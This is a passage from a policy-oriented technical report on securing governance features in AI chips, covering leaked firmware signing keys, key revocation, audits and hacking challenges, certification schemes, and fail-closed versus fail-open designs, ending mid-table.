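| PKfail | Test keys left in products | Almost 900 device models | Firmware released from May 2012 to June 2024 | Possible with new firmware |
| MSI | Theft of signing keys | 116 products through Boot Guard keys, 57 through other firmware keys | From 2023 for the life of the Boot Guard products | Impossible for the Boot Guard keys, whose fingerprint is in fuses |
| Nvidia | Theft of code-signing certificates | Windows computers that still accepted them (no count published) | Misused in 2022, though they had expired in 2014 and 2018 | Possible by blocking the certificates |
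| EntrySign | A signature check that depended on a published key | AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 | About eight years from the first Zen processors | Possible with new firmware from each computer's maker |

#### Test keys in finished products

American Megatrends International (AMI) supplies start-up firmware that PC makers adapt. Its sample version contained a test Platform Key, the master key that controls which software a PC may start. AMI expected each maker to replace the key, which carried labels such as "DO NOT TRUST", but many left it in. Dell replaced it in only some product lines.

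A supplier's employee apparently then published the private half of one test key on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a file protected by a four-character password. After Binarly announced the problem in July 2024, people sent it 10,095 firmware images to check. According to LABScon (2024), 791 of them (about 8%) contained an untrusted key. TechSpot reported that the affected products included voting machines, cash machines and medical devices.

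Owners can install new firmware or, as CERT/CC advises, use a tool that replaces the key. Matrosov and Pagani found no affected devices among those released in early 2025. However, they found another test key on some Supermicro servers. It may be stored in one-time programmable memory, where nobody could replace it. Supermicro rejected the finding, saying it guarded the test key as carefully as its production key.

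#### Keys stolen from a manufacturer

In spring 2023 a ransomware group stole 1.5 terabytes of data from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. It demanded $4 million, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*, and later published the data. The files included four private keys for Boot Guard, an Intel technology that checks a PC's firmware before it runs. Duo's report of the discovery and Matrosov and Pagani's later review both put the number of affected products at 116, though Binarly (2023) once put it at 166.

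Intel told ServeTheHome (2023) that computer makers create their own Boot Guard keys and that the keys stolen from MSI were not Intel's. Affected MSI computers will still accept firmware signed with a stolen Boot Guard key for as long as they work, because the key's fingerprint is in the hardware.

The theft was so damaging partly because a few keys covered many products. Using more keys limits the damage from each leak, but Matrosov and Pagani note that more keys are harder to track and protect. Keys can also leak without being stolen. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani found two private Boot Guard keys in a firmware update package for computers made by Clevo.

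#### Certificates that still worked after expiry

In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign drivers and other Windows programs, but not the firmware that runs on its chips. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for some drivers. Within days, criminals were signing malware with the stolen certificates. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) advised administrators to block them and quoted a consultant who expected Microsoft to add them to its revocation list.

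An expiry date on a firmware key would do little to stop an owner who controls the computer's time, because a chip that has just powered on usually has no trustworthy clock.

#### A published key in a signature check

AMD signs the microcode patches for its processors, and each processor reduces a patch to a short fingerprint before checking the signature. AMD calculated the fingerprint with CMAC, a function that is secure only while its key stays secret. Google's researchers found the key in an old Zen 1 processor and recognised it as an example key from a NIST standard. Openwall's *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) quotes their finding that AMD had reused the key until at least Zen 4.

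A contributor to the oss-sec mailing list's *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* argued that any fixed key would have failed. The researchers apparently had the key before they recognised it, and every processor needs the same one to check the same patches. AMD's mistake was to use CMAC where it needed a function that stays secure without a secret.

Exploiting the flaw requires administrator rights, which limits the danger on an ordinary server, but the owner of an AI chip already has those rights. The flaw has also been slow to fix. Ubuntu said in April 2026 that an operating-system update can't fully fix it, because computers need new start-up firmware from their makers. Computers without that firmware can't accept AMD's newer patches, so they stay on the last compatible release, from October 2025.

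### Revoking keys and blocking old firmware

After a leak, the manufacturer can revoke the stolen key by burning a fuse that makes the chip reject it. The chip must already hold the fingerprint of a spare key, or it cannot verify new firmware.

Revocation doesn't stop an owner from reinstalling genuine old firmware with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this by giving each firmware release a security version number and storing a minimum version in the chip's fuses. When the manufacturer fixes a serious flaw, it raises the minimum, and the chip will not run older firmware.

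Both methods can be used only a limited number of times because burned fuses are permanent. Caliptra's version counter must be able to reach at least 64, and CHIPS Alliance expects manufacturers to use it sparingly. 64 steps would last just over five years if a manufacturer raised the counter monthly, or 16 years if it did so quarterly. Manufacturers should therefore raise it only for security fixes.

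Caliptra also has a fuse that disables rollback protection, for customers who manage old firmware some other way. The chip's attestations include the state of this fuse, and a verifier should reject any chip with the fuse burned.

An owner who benefits from a stolen key can decline the update that revokes it. Rejecting the old firmware's attestations doesn't stop the chip from running. If a feature is meant to restrict a chip, its designers could make each new licence require the current minimum firmware version, so that an owner who declined the update would eventually be unable to use the chip.

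### What happens when a chip has three production keys

OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes a chip with four slots for each of two types of signing key. The first slot holds a test key that doesn't work in production, which leaves three for production keys. The factory locks the slots, so nobody can add keys later, but the manufacturer can still revoke them. For simplicity, suppose each slot holds one key and leaks occur in the second, fourth and fifth years.

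- **Year 2:** Someone steals key 1. The manufacturer signs new firmware with key 2, waits for the chip to install it and then revokes key 1. If it revoked key 1 first, the chip would reject its existing firmware and fail to start.
- **Year 4:** Key 2 leaks, and the manufacturer moves to key 3 in the same way.
- **Year 5:** Key 3 leaks, and no spare remains. If the manufacturer revokes key 3, the chip can't start. If it doesn't, the thief can sign firmware that the chip will run.

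If leaks happen independently and m is the average number over a chip's life, the chance of at least three is

1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2)

If a key leaks once every ten years on average, a chip with a six-year life has a 2% chance of running out of keys. The chance rises to 12% with one leak every five years and 58% with one every two years. Adding more key slots before tape-out would reduce this risk and take little storage. OpenTitan needs 108 bytes for one key of each type, so 16 more pairs would take about 1.7 kilobytes.

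But leaks may not be independent. MSI lost four Boot Guard keys and 27 other signing keys in one theft, and three production keys kept in the same building could leak together. For one of its key types, CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the keys in HSMs in different parts of the world.

### Who should hold a treaty's signing key

The vendor is the most practical holder of the signing key because it knows the firmware, already has a signing system and can release fixes quickly. But companies lose keys, and a vendor has to obey its own government. That obligation may be acceptable for an export licence, where the vendor's government is probably the verifier.

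A single state could afford better security than most companies, and the treaty could name the agency responsible. But rivals would have to trust that agency not to approve firmware that spied on their chips or switched them off, and they are unlikely to accept that.

A threshold signature scheme lets n parties share control of a signing key. Each holds a share of the key, and any t of them can sign together, but a smaller group can't. No party ever has the whole key, and the chip receives one ordinary signature.

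The threshold has to balance forgery against deadlock. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief during the chip's life, and a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when needed. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Holders needed | Chance that a thief can forge signatures | Chance that the parties can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
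| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The calculation that favors the 3-of-5 arrangement does not account for alliances. If each rival holds two shares and a neutral party holds the fifth, the neutral party decides every dispute. If one rival and two of its allies hold three shares, they can sign anything.

The parties should therefore set different approval rules for different decisions. New firmware could harm either side, so both should have to approve it. A prover might then block the repair of a flaw that helped it cheat, so the treaty should let the verifier reject the old version after a fixed number of days. Licence renewals need a lower approval threshold, or one hostile key holder could stop compliant chips.

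Caliptra comes close to supporting joint control of firmware signing, because its firmware needs two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the chip's owner. A treaty could give the parties joint control of the owner's signing key and leave the vendor's in place. The chip would then run only firmware that both the vendor and the parties had approved. Caliptra also requires or supports signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Threshold methods, which split signing among several parties, are less mature for these signatures than for older kinds, so the parties would need time to test them.

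They would also need to agree on the key's holders before provisioning starts, since its fingerprint goes into the fuses. CHIPS Alliance allows someone to burn in the fingerprint of the owner's key after delivery. That would leave more time for negotiation, but an inspector would then have to check every chip in the field.

### Factory shortcuts and the records that reveal them

If the production keys aren't ready when the first batch arrives, the factory can hold the chips back or provision them with test keys. Holding them back has an obvious daily cost, while the harm from test keys may not appear for years. The table lists the use of test keys and other shortcuts that are tempting under a deadline.

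| Shortcut | Danger | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning with test keys | Anyone with the test key can sign firmware | Key fingerprints read from finished chips, compared with the approved list |
| Keeping a signing key in an ordinary file | A thief can copy it unnoticed | No HSM record of the key's creation, or more signed releases than the HSM logged |
| Injecting secrets from a prepared list because the on-chip generator is slow or faulty | Someone keeps the list, or two chips get the same secret | Provisioning logs that show injection, and matching public keys |
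| Signing certificate requests without checking that a chip made them | Certificates for chips that don't exist | More certificates than chips tested |
| Leaving the spare key slots empty | The first leak has no remedy | Fuse readings from finished chips |
| Certifying a chip again after a failed test without cancelling the first certificate | Two valid identities for one serial number | Duplicate serial numbers in the registry |

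The second shortcut is common, and manufacturers' tools encourage it. Binarly found that most tools for creating keys for technologies such as Boot Guard expect to read the private key from a file.

An auditor can catch several of these shortcuts by comparing totals. Suppose the HSM signed 100,400 certificates, and the factory shipped 100,000 chips and scrapped another 350, cancelling their certificates. That leaves 50 certificates to explain. Most may come from interrupted tests, but if even one carried a real chip's serial number, an ordinary computer could use it to answer location requests as if it were that chip.

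The HSM's log is the best starting point, because factory staff can't easily edit it. The shipping and scrap records come from the factory, so a verifier should also count some batches itself. When Binarly disagreed with Intel after the MSI leak, it similarly argued that even if a vendor's documentation is perfect, nobody knows whether the vendor followed it without checking the products that reach customers.

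## Commissioning security audits, red-teaming and certification

The value of an outside review of a governance feature depends on what the reviewers could examine, how long they had, and whether they were free to publish.

### What each kind of review can find

Reviewers can begin before the chip exists. They write a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want and which parts of the chip an attacker could reach. Then they read the firmware's source code and the RTL, the code from which design software generates the circuits.

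Other tests need a real chip. In fault injection, testers disturb the chip at a chosen moment, for example with a dip in voltage or a flash of laser light, so that it skips an instruction or misreads a value. In side-channel analysis, they measure the chip's timing, power use or radio emissions and try to work out a secret from them. In imaging, they open the package and examine the circuits directly, which usually destroys the chip.

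| Kind of review | Earliest start | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and design documents | Before tape-out | Missing protections and misplaced trust | Mistakes made in carrying out the design |
| Source code and RTL | Before tape-out | Logic errors in boot code and key handling | Physical leaks and factory errors |
| Firmware audit on a running chip | First silicon, once secure boot works | Faults in how hardware and firmware interact | Anything outside the agreed scope |
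| Fault injection, side channels and imaging | First silicon, then again on the final stepping | Leaks and weaknesses that the design files don't show | Attacks that need better equipment than the laboratory has |
| Public challenge | When outsiders can get the chip | Attacks nobody on the project considered | Whatever the prize is too small to attract |

The most important parts of a governance feature need both early and late reviews. IOActive (2026), a company that does such reviews, recommends both an RTL review and physical tests for a chip's root of trust, security processor, long-term secrets and cryptographic circuits. Reviewers should check the boot code first, because only a respin can correct it. A respin can also change power use and timing, so the results of physical tests on an early stepping don't fully apply to the next one.

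Reading the design finds many bugs but not all. In the Hack@DAC competition, teams of experts hunt for security bugs that the organisers planted in an open-source chip design. *HardFails*, a 2019 study that grew out of the competition, also tested leading formal verification tools on such bugs. Some kinds escaped both the experts and the tools, particularly those that arise when several parts of a chip interact, as they do in a location reply.

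### What reviewers found in TDX and Caliptra

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a virtual machine from whoever operates the server it runs on. This makes it fairly similar to a governance feature, which also faces an opponent who controls the computer. Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, resembles a governance feature even more closely.

| Review | Staff | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
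| Google on TDX 1.0, published in 2023 | Five named reviewers, working with Intel's engineers | Nine months | 81 possible lines of attack, ten confirmed vulnerabilities |
| Microsoft on TDX 1.5 | Microsoft researchers, with Intel's engineers answering questions | Ended with two weeks on site | 29 lines of attack, six vulnerabilities, 15 recommendations |
| Google on TDX 1.5, in 2025 | Google's cloud security team and two Intel research teams | Five months | Five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses |
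| NCC Group on Caliptra, in 2023 | Two consultants, with two more supervising | 30 person-days | 26 vulnerabilities |

Google's first review of Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) examined source code that Intel had not yet released (Google Project Zero, 2023). *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the results, and SecurityWeek reported that code changes dealt with nine of the ten vulnerabilities. A year earlier, Google had worked with AMD in the same way to review the AMD Secure Processor, which does a similar job in AMD's chips.

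Intel then added features to TDX, including one that moves a protected virtual machine to another server while it is running. Microsoft and Google each examined the new version. According to Intel, three of Microsoft's six findings broke TDX's basic promise to keep a customer's data confidential and intact. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports that Google found a way for the server's operator to take over a protected machine completely. Google also found lesser weaknesses, which are counted in Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*. Google's report refers to Microsoft's, so Google was still finding serious flaws in a version that Microsoft had already covered. Google also ran two automatic code checkers, as it had in 2023, and they found little.

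All three TDX reviews had access that a hostile verifier wouldn't normally get, including to unpublished source code and Intel's engineers. They also concentrated on code, and a review of that kind doesn't cover attacks on the memory connections of a running server, which researchers published in 2025.

The Caliptra audit was much shorter, at thirty person-days, or three working weeks for two people. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of the boot code and firmware, carried out in August and September 2023 and paid for by Microsoft. The firmware contained hundreds of passages where the programmers had switched off the language's usual memory checks. The consultants could not get through them all, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach from outside. They also judged Caliptra's defences against fault injection incomplete,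 based on reading the code rather than attacking a chip.

NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra. Retesting in the second week of October found one new problem, and the developers had fixed everything in the report by October 13. The most serious flaw in the boot code let the surrounding chip interfere with a check, so that Caliptra verified genuine firmware but then ran something else.

A flaw of the same general kind became public three years later, in August 2026. OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) recorded that in version 2.1 of the boot code, an attacker who already controlled a neighbouring processor could alter firmware after Caliptra had checked it. The chip's attestation would still identify the genuine firmware, so a verifier would not detect the change. The oldest affected release dates from February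 2026, about six months before the flaw became public.

New boot code corrects this, but a company that had already manufactured chips with the old code would have needed a respin. Its chips might still have been safe, because the attack also requires access to an area of memory that some designers will have protected. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), published the same day, describes a second flaw, in Caliptra's debug unlocking. An approval meant for one chip could work on others that share the same unlocking authority, so an inspector who approved unlocking one broken chip might have allowed others to be unlocked too.

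The 2023 audit could not have caught bugs in code written later, so a verifier who reads that a chip contains "audited" Caliptra should ask which version the auditors reviewed.

### The Open Compute Project's SAFE scheme

Large cloud companies used to review their suppliers' chips privately. Microsoft says that only the company that commissioned a review got assurance from it. In 2023, Microsoft and Google set up a shared scheme, the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE), with the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. The Caliptra audit followed SAFE's rules.

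*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a security review in which an approved company first checks the vendor's threat model, or writes one if none exists. The review then has up to three scopes, each building on the one before. Scope 1 covers vulnerabilities in a single component, Scope 2 covers trust between components, and Scope 3 covers physical attacks and may include fault injection. In one recent Scope 3 review, the reviewers quickly showed that it was plausible to bypass a chip's secure boot by injecting faults.

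After the vendor has made its corrections, the SAFE reviewers retest them and, if the vendor asks, write a short public report. They can refuse to issue it if the vendor withheld too much information. SAFE has no pass mark, and a vendor disappointed with the result can keep it private by not requesting a report.

That arrangement suits a cloud company, which can refuse to buy from a supplier that withholds its report. A verifier may not have that leverage, so before the review starts, the treaty or licence would have to require the supplier to publish the report, or at least give it to the verifier. It should also require Scope 3, since a chip with a SAFE report may have gone through only Scope 1.

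The SAFE scheme handles frequent firmware releases reasonably well because reviewers can review only what has changed. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* anticipates 75–90% less code review on follow-up releases. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added a companion standard, S.O.L.I.D., which sets security requirements for particular kinds of device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* says that SAFE had lacked guidance on what to build towards. Judging by the published descriptions, neither scheme has requirements for a meter or a location report, so the parties would need to write their own.

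### How outsiders broke the RP2350

The best public record of a red-team exercise on a finished chip is for the RP2350, a small processor that Raspberry Pi sells for about a dollar. It has secure boot, fuses that store keys and settings, and detectors that stop the chip if its supply voltage jumps. Raspberry Pi launched the chip in August 2024 and offered $10,000 to the first person who could, within a month, read a secret stored in its fuses.

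When nobody had won Raspberry Pi's prize for breaking its chip's security by the original deadline, the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries. It had also paid a security team, Hextree, to evaluate the chip, and Hextree found a fifth attack. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes all five attacks, each of which requires physical access to the chip.

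| Found by | Kind of flaw | Remedy for chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | A power fault made the chip misread its security settings at start-up, which reopened debugging | None |
| Marius Muench | A restart function in the boot code trusted its inputs, so a voltage fault could lead it to run unsigned code | Settings that disable the function |
| Kévin Courdesses | A laser fault made the boot code check the signature on the wrong data | None |
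| IOActive | An ion beam made stored fuse bits visible, though only as combined pairs | Store secrets in a form that the combined pairs don't reveal |
| Hextree, on commission | Electromagnetic faults stopped the chip from locking part of its fuse memory | Switch off firmware updates over USB |

A manager who closed the exercise after the first month would have reported that the chip had withstood public attack. Muench said that his entry took several months and led him into many dead ends. Some of the defences also proved weaker than their designers had believed, and Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well the voltage detectors worked, how hard it is to inject several faults in a row, and how much a laser attack costs. Courdesses had built his laser equipment himself on a limited budget.

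Raspberry Pi had promised one prize but paid all four entrants in full, for a total of $80,000. It announced the corrected stepping, A4, at the end of July 2025, about seven months after the contest deadline and almost a year after the chip's launch. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, a metal-layer respin was enough to replace the boot code and correct the circuit that reads the fuses. Raspberry Pi had first tested some of the fixes in an intermediate stepping, A3.

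The respin did not fix the flaw IOActive found, because it lies in the fuse memory, a standard component that Raspberry Pi bought from a supplier. IOActive believes its method would work on all memories of this type, though it had tried only this one. Anyone who keeps an AI chip's device secret in such fuses should therefore assume that a well-equipped laboratory can read it, and should at least store it in the recommended form.

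By the time Raspberry Pi withdrew its remaining stock of the old stepping, it had sold more than half a million circuit boards with the chip. That hardly matters for most hobbyists, but if those chips had carried a governance feature, the verifier would have faced that many devices with published flaws, including two flaws that had no remedy.

A second challenge, on the RP2350's encryption software, began on the day of the A4 announcement. Almost six months later it had no winner, so Raspberry Pi removed one layer of defence to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026 (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*). The lack of a winner doesn't show whether the encryption is good or whether, as one reader commented, the $20,000 prize was too low to attract people with the necessary skills.

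An AI chip would be harder to test through a hacking contest. An entrant can ruin 50 Raspberry Pi RP2350 microcontrollers for about $55, whereas 50 Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each cost $1.5 million. The chipmaker would have to lend or give chips to the attackers and decide whom to trust with them.

### Where AI chips stand

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, asked whether the security features built into AI chips could support a treaty. They drew on published work and 18 expert interviews, and concluded that features in the current and next generation of chips were unlikely to be robust. They gave six reasons:

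| Weakness | Their evidence or argument |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Lone researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features, although some products, such as iPhones, have become much harder to break |
| Poor security practices | Companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their chips, and AI chips lack a separate module used only for security |
| Speed competes with security | Security can slow a chip down or delay its release |
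| Untrusted suppliers | The verifier may not trust the chip's designer or factory |
| Untrusted surroundings | The prover controls the building and the computers around the chip |
| Little room for repair | Nobody can patch most hardware flaws, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion |

The first two describe how companies behaved at the time, which could change. The other four are inherent in the task, though Baker and colleagues think inspections and disclosure of designs could reduce some of them. They also acknowledge that existing features might prove secure enough.

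Baker and colleagues base their claim about outside testing mainly on interviews with academics, who might not hear about confidential work. The TDX reviews are a clear exception to that claim, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Intel has had such partnerships. They also note a statement that Nvidia had no bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws.

Nvidia has since started a bug bounty programme. Barlow (2025), in *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program*, announced private bounties and an unpaid vulnerability reporting scheme that covers all Nvidia products. By November 2026, a public bounty was also receiving reports. Nvidia still states on one page that it has no bounty, but that page is presumably out of date. The public programme covers two software packages for programmers and data centres, not the chips. Nvidia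 pays at most $15,000, less than Raspberry Pi offered for breaking a one-dollar processor. It also excludes attacks that need physical access, which a chip's owner always has.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, examines Nvidia's H100 from outside and describes two security components on the chip. The statement that AI chips have no dedicated security module therefore needs some correction. The first component, the Foundation Security Processor, starts early and checks the signatures on other firmware. The second, SEC2, is an engine Nvidia designed for confidential computing, and only it can use the chip's identity key. Baker and colleagues had pointed to a third, more general processor on the same chip.

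Nvidia keeps most of the H100's firmware secret, so Gu and colleagues had to infer much of its security design by intercepting messages and comparing them with patents. The patents and a company talk disagreed about which engine produces attestations. The experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed wanted a separate module because it would be simple enough to check, whereas outsiders can't easily check whether the H100's engines are well built. Gu and colleagues also excluded attacks that open the chip's package, which they considered too difficult and too likely to destroy the chip, but an owner with thousands of H100s could spare a few.

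Nvidia's practice has improved since 2025, mostly in software, but the company has published no review of its AI chips' security hardware comparable to the TDX reviews.

### What Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3 cover

Certification differs from an audit in having a fixed standard and an official body that signs the result. Two schemes matter here.

Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, the vendor states in a document what its product protects, against what kind of attacker and in which configuration. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a government body such as Germany's BSI issues the certificate. The assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thorough the evaluation was. For security chips at the higher levels, evaluators also try side-channel and fault attacks. A vendor can still leave an inconvenient attack or operating mode out of its claims. The certificate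 for Taiwan's smartcards, for example, covered only a mode with the health tests on.

FIPS 140-3 is an American and Canadian standard for the part of a product that performs encryption and holds keys. Laboratories check that the part's algorithms give correct results, that it tests itself and that it handles keys properly. The standard has four levels, and the main physical requirement at Level 2 is that tampering should leave visible signs. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 has reached Level 2. That gives a verifier some evidence about the chip's cryptography, but FIPS 140-3 doesn't cover whether a meter counts correctly or a location reply arrives on time.

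FIPS 140 validation has two stages, one at a laboratory and one at NIST. NIST says it doesn't know when a laboratory will submit its report on a module, and the first stage can take more than a year. In autumn 2025, the *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* from sec-certs, a research project that tracks certificates, listed a storage product that had been at the laboratory stage since March 2024. The H100 was on the same list.

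NIST's stage can take a year, most of it spent waiting for the review to begin. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for a security module in Amazon's servers, the module spent 377 days at this stage up to June 2026, about 329 of them before NIST began its review. The queue may have become much shorter since. A security controller for Nvidia's Vera processor joined it on 21 August 2026. According to sec-certs, the controller entered review 26 days later, and it was still in review 51 days after that. Two cases are too few for a forecast, so a planner would need to check the current queue.

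The H100's NIST certificate is number 5446. Mobile-ID's *NIST CMVP Validation Record* shows that NIST issued number 5331 on 16 June 2026, so the H100's must be later. Nvidia had offered early access to the chip's confidential computing in July 2023, so customers used the feature for about three years before it had a certificate, by which time Nvidia was selling newer chips.

A respin makes this worse. The certificate applies to the one part number and firmware version listed in the Mobile-ID record. A new stepping is a different part, so the vendor has to go back to the laboratory, which can usually concentrate on the changes, and then to NIST. Most AI chips probably need at least one respin, so it makes sense to prepare the documents early but submit only the final stepping. Firmware updates cause the same problem more often. If a rule requires certified firmware, an owner may have to keep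 running a version with a known flaw while the fix awaits approval. The rule should allow the verifier to approve an urgent fix first and have the laboratory check it afterwards.

### EUCLEAK and 80 evaluations

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), published in September 2024, described a flaw in the cryptographic library that Infineon supplies with its security chips. The flaw affected ECDSA signatures, whereas ROCA, an earlier flaw in Infineon's software, affected RSA key generation. The duration of one step in the ECDSA calculation varied slightly with the secret nonce, so an attacker who measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes could work out the private key.

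Roche demonstrated the flaw on a YubiKey 5. His company, NinjaLab, says the library had contained it for 14 years and had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. Those evaluations are supposed to include side-channel tests. Exploiting the flaw takes skill and expensive equipment, so NinjaLab still recommends using an affected YubiKey rather than none. But if an AI chip's governance feature signed location replies with such a library, a well-equipped owner could copy the chip's key.

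All 80 evaluations missed the flaw. If each had an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it was 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02%. Either each evaluation had a very small chance, below 1%, or they were not independent. The second seems more likely, and it would mean that laboratories evaluating a new chip with an old library relied on earlier results, as they have good reason to do. A component shared by 80 certified products may therefore have actually been examined only a few times.

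Infineon had a patch when Roche published, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the patch had not yet passed a new evaluation. The BSI later issued three new certificates, all with 2024 numbers, for Infineon security chips with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. So recertifying a narrow change can be fairly quick when the vendor and the authority both want it.

This was not the first such miss. Roche recalls that in 2021 NinjaLab published a side-channel flaw in certified chips from NXP, another large maker. Certification does appear to do some good. The researchers who run sec-certs compared Common Criteria certificates with public vulnerability records and found that certain certification requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. A certificate is useful evidence that a vendor has done the routine work properly, but weak evidence that a chip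 will withstand attack by a determined owner.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

A company or verifier that commissions a review has to decide when to stop. The number of flaws found is a poor guide, because twenty findings may mean that the reviewers were thorough or that the design is bad.

Hiring two teams that don't communicate gives a better indication. If the first finds a flaws, the second finds b, and c of them are the same, a rough estimate of the total is

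N = a × b / c

Suppose two teams find 12 and 10 flaws, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. If only two were in common, the estimate would rise to 60, with 40 still to find. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so it is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

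The organiser can also plant flaws in a copy of the design, as Hack@DAC does. If reviewers find six of ten planted flaws, they have probably missed a sizeable share of the real ones too. The organiser must keep the copy well separated from the files that go to the factory.

Neither method gives any information about attacks that both teams lacked the equipment to try. To cover those, the contract needs to list the attack methods in advance, including laser fault injection and imaging, and provide enough chips of the final stepping for the testers to destroy. It should also pay for a retest, since the Caliptra retest found a new problem, and specify who is told about an unrepaired flaw and when. If the verifier's own laboratory takes part, the prover will want the laboratory to report its findings, but no contract can prove that it has reported all of them.

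## Testing for false lockouts and choosing how the feature fails

Outside reviewers mostly look for ways to get past a governance feature, but a feature can also fail by stopping or slowing a chip whose owner has broken no rule. Nobody can rule out these false lockouts, so designers have to decide before tape-out what a chip should do when its check stops working.

### Fail-closed, fail-open and the designs in between

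When a fault prevents the check, a fail-closed feature stops the chip, and a fail-open feature lets it run unchecked. Failing open avoids locking out honest owners when a fault occurs, but a dishonest owner can cause many of these faults on purpose. For example, the owner can unplug the network cable, which the chip can't distinguish from a broken licence server.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small licence-checking circuits across a chip and designing them to fail closed. Each circuit holds an allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises the allowance, and every authorised operation lowers it by one. At zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip it controls. Nobody could reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room, but such a chip would run out of allowance without one.

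The circuits have to be extremely reliable, because one that halts by mistake can spoil the whole chip's work. If a chip has 10,000 of them and should have no more than one false lockout in a million days, each circuit can halt by mistake only once in 10 billion days.

Designers of American nuclear weapons face a similar demand, known as "always/never": a weapon must always work when the president authorises its use, and never otherwise. Any lock that prevents unauthorised use can jam and block authorised use. AI chips are harder in one respect, because the soldiers who guard a weapon want it to meet both requirements, while a chip's owner may care only that the chip always works. But an AI chip that stops for an hour is a nuisance, and one unlicensed chip does little harm. Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The parties can therefore set numerical limits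 for both false lockouts and unauthorised use, and choose a design between the two extremes.

| Design | When the check fails | Cost to an honest owner | What a cheating owner gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | The chip stops at once | All work until the repair | Nothing |
| Grace period | The chip runs until its current licence expires | None, if the repair comes in time | Use of the chip until then |
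| Reduced speed | The chip slows down | Most of its speed | The remaining speed |
| Alarm only | The chip runs and the verifier investigates | Time spent answering questions | Use of the chip until someone acts |
| Override by several parties | The chip restarts once enough key holders agree | A wait for approvals | Extra use, if it can fake a convincing fault |
| Fail-open | The chip runs unchecked | None | Unlimited use, if it can cause the fault |

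In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) describe how to build the reduced-speed option. They object to complete shutdown because it also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, they restricted the chip's shared cache and the paths to it. Cutting a resource to an eighth lowered performance by up to 80%. The added circuits were negligible in size. The effect depended strongly on the task. Slower cache responses greatly reduced a language model's performance while it generated text, but had almost no effect while it processed the prompt. The simulations covered running models but not training them, so a designer would have to measure the effect on training separately.

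Slowing a chip can also do more damage than stopping it. Chips in a large training run work in step, so one slow chip holds back all the others. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips, says that slow machines are harder to find than dead ones because they may not produce an error code. Operators noticed them only by comparing speeds across sessions. If a governance feature slows a chip, the chip should therefore report this clearly to its owner, who can then replace it.

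An alarm without enforcement is the safest choice for a new feature, because a mistake leads only to an inquiry. It suits location reports, where a missing reply has many innocent explanations. It is less useful if the verifier can't act on a confirmed violation.

### Three real lockouts

AI chips with enforced licences don't exist yet, but consumer products have locked out many legitimate customers. The table draws on Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007), PlayStation.Blog's *PlayStation Network Service Restored* (2010), GameSpot's *PS3 crashes end, PSN service fully restored*, and accounts of the Chromecast failure by Google (2025) and Thomson (2025).

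| Lockout | Cause | Scale | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Genuine Advantage, a check for pirated copies of Windows, August 2007 | Servers rejected genuine copies | Fewer than 12,000 computers | About 20 hours |
| PlayStation 3, March 2010 | The console's clock treated 2010 as a leap year | Every model except the slim one (Sony gave no number) | Nearly a day |
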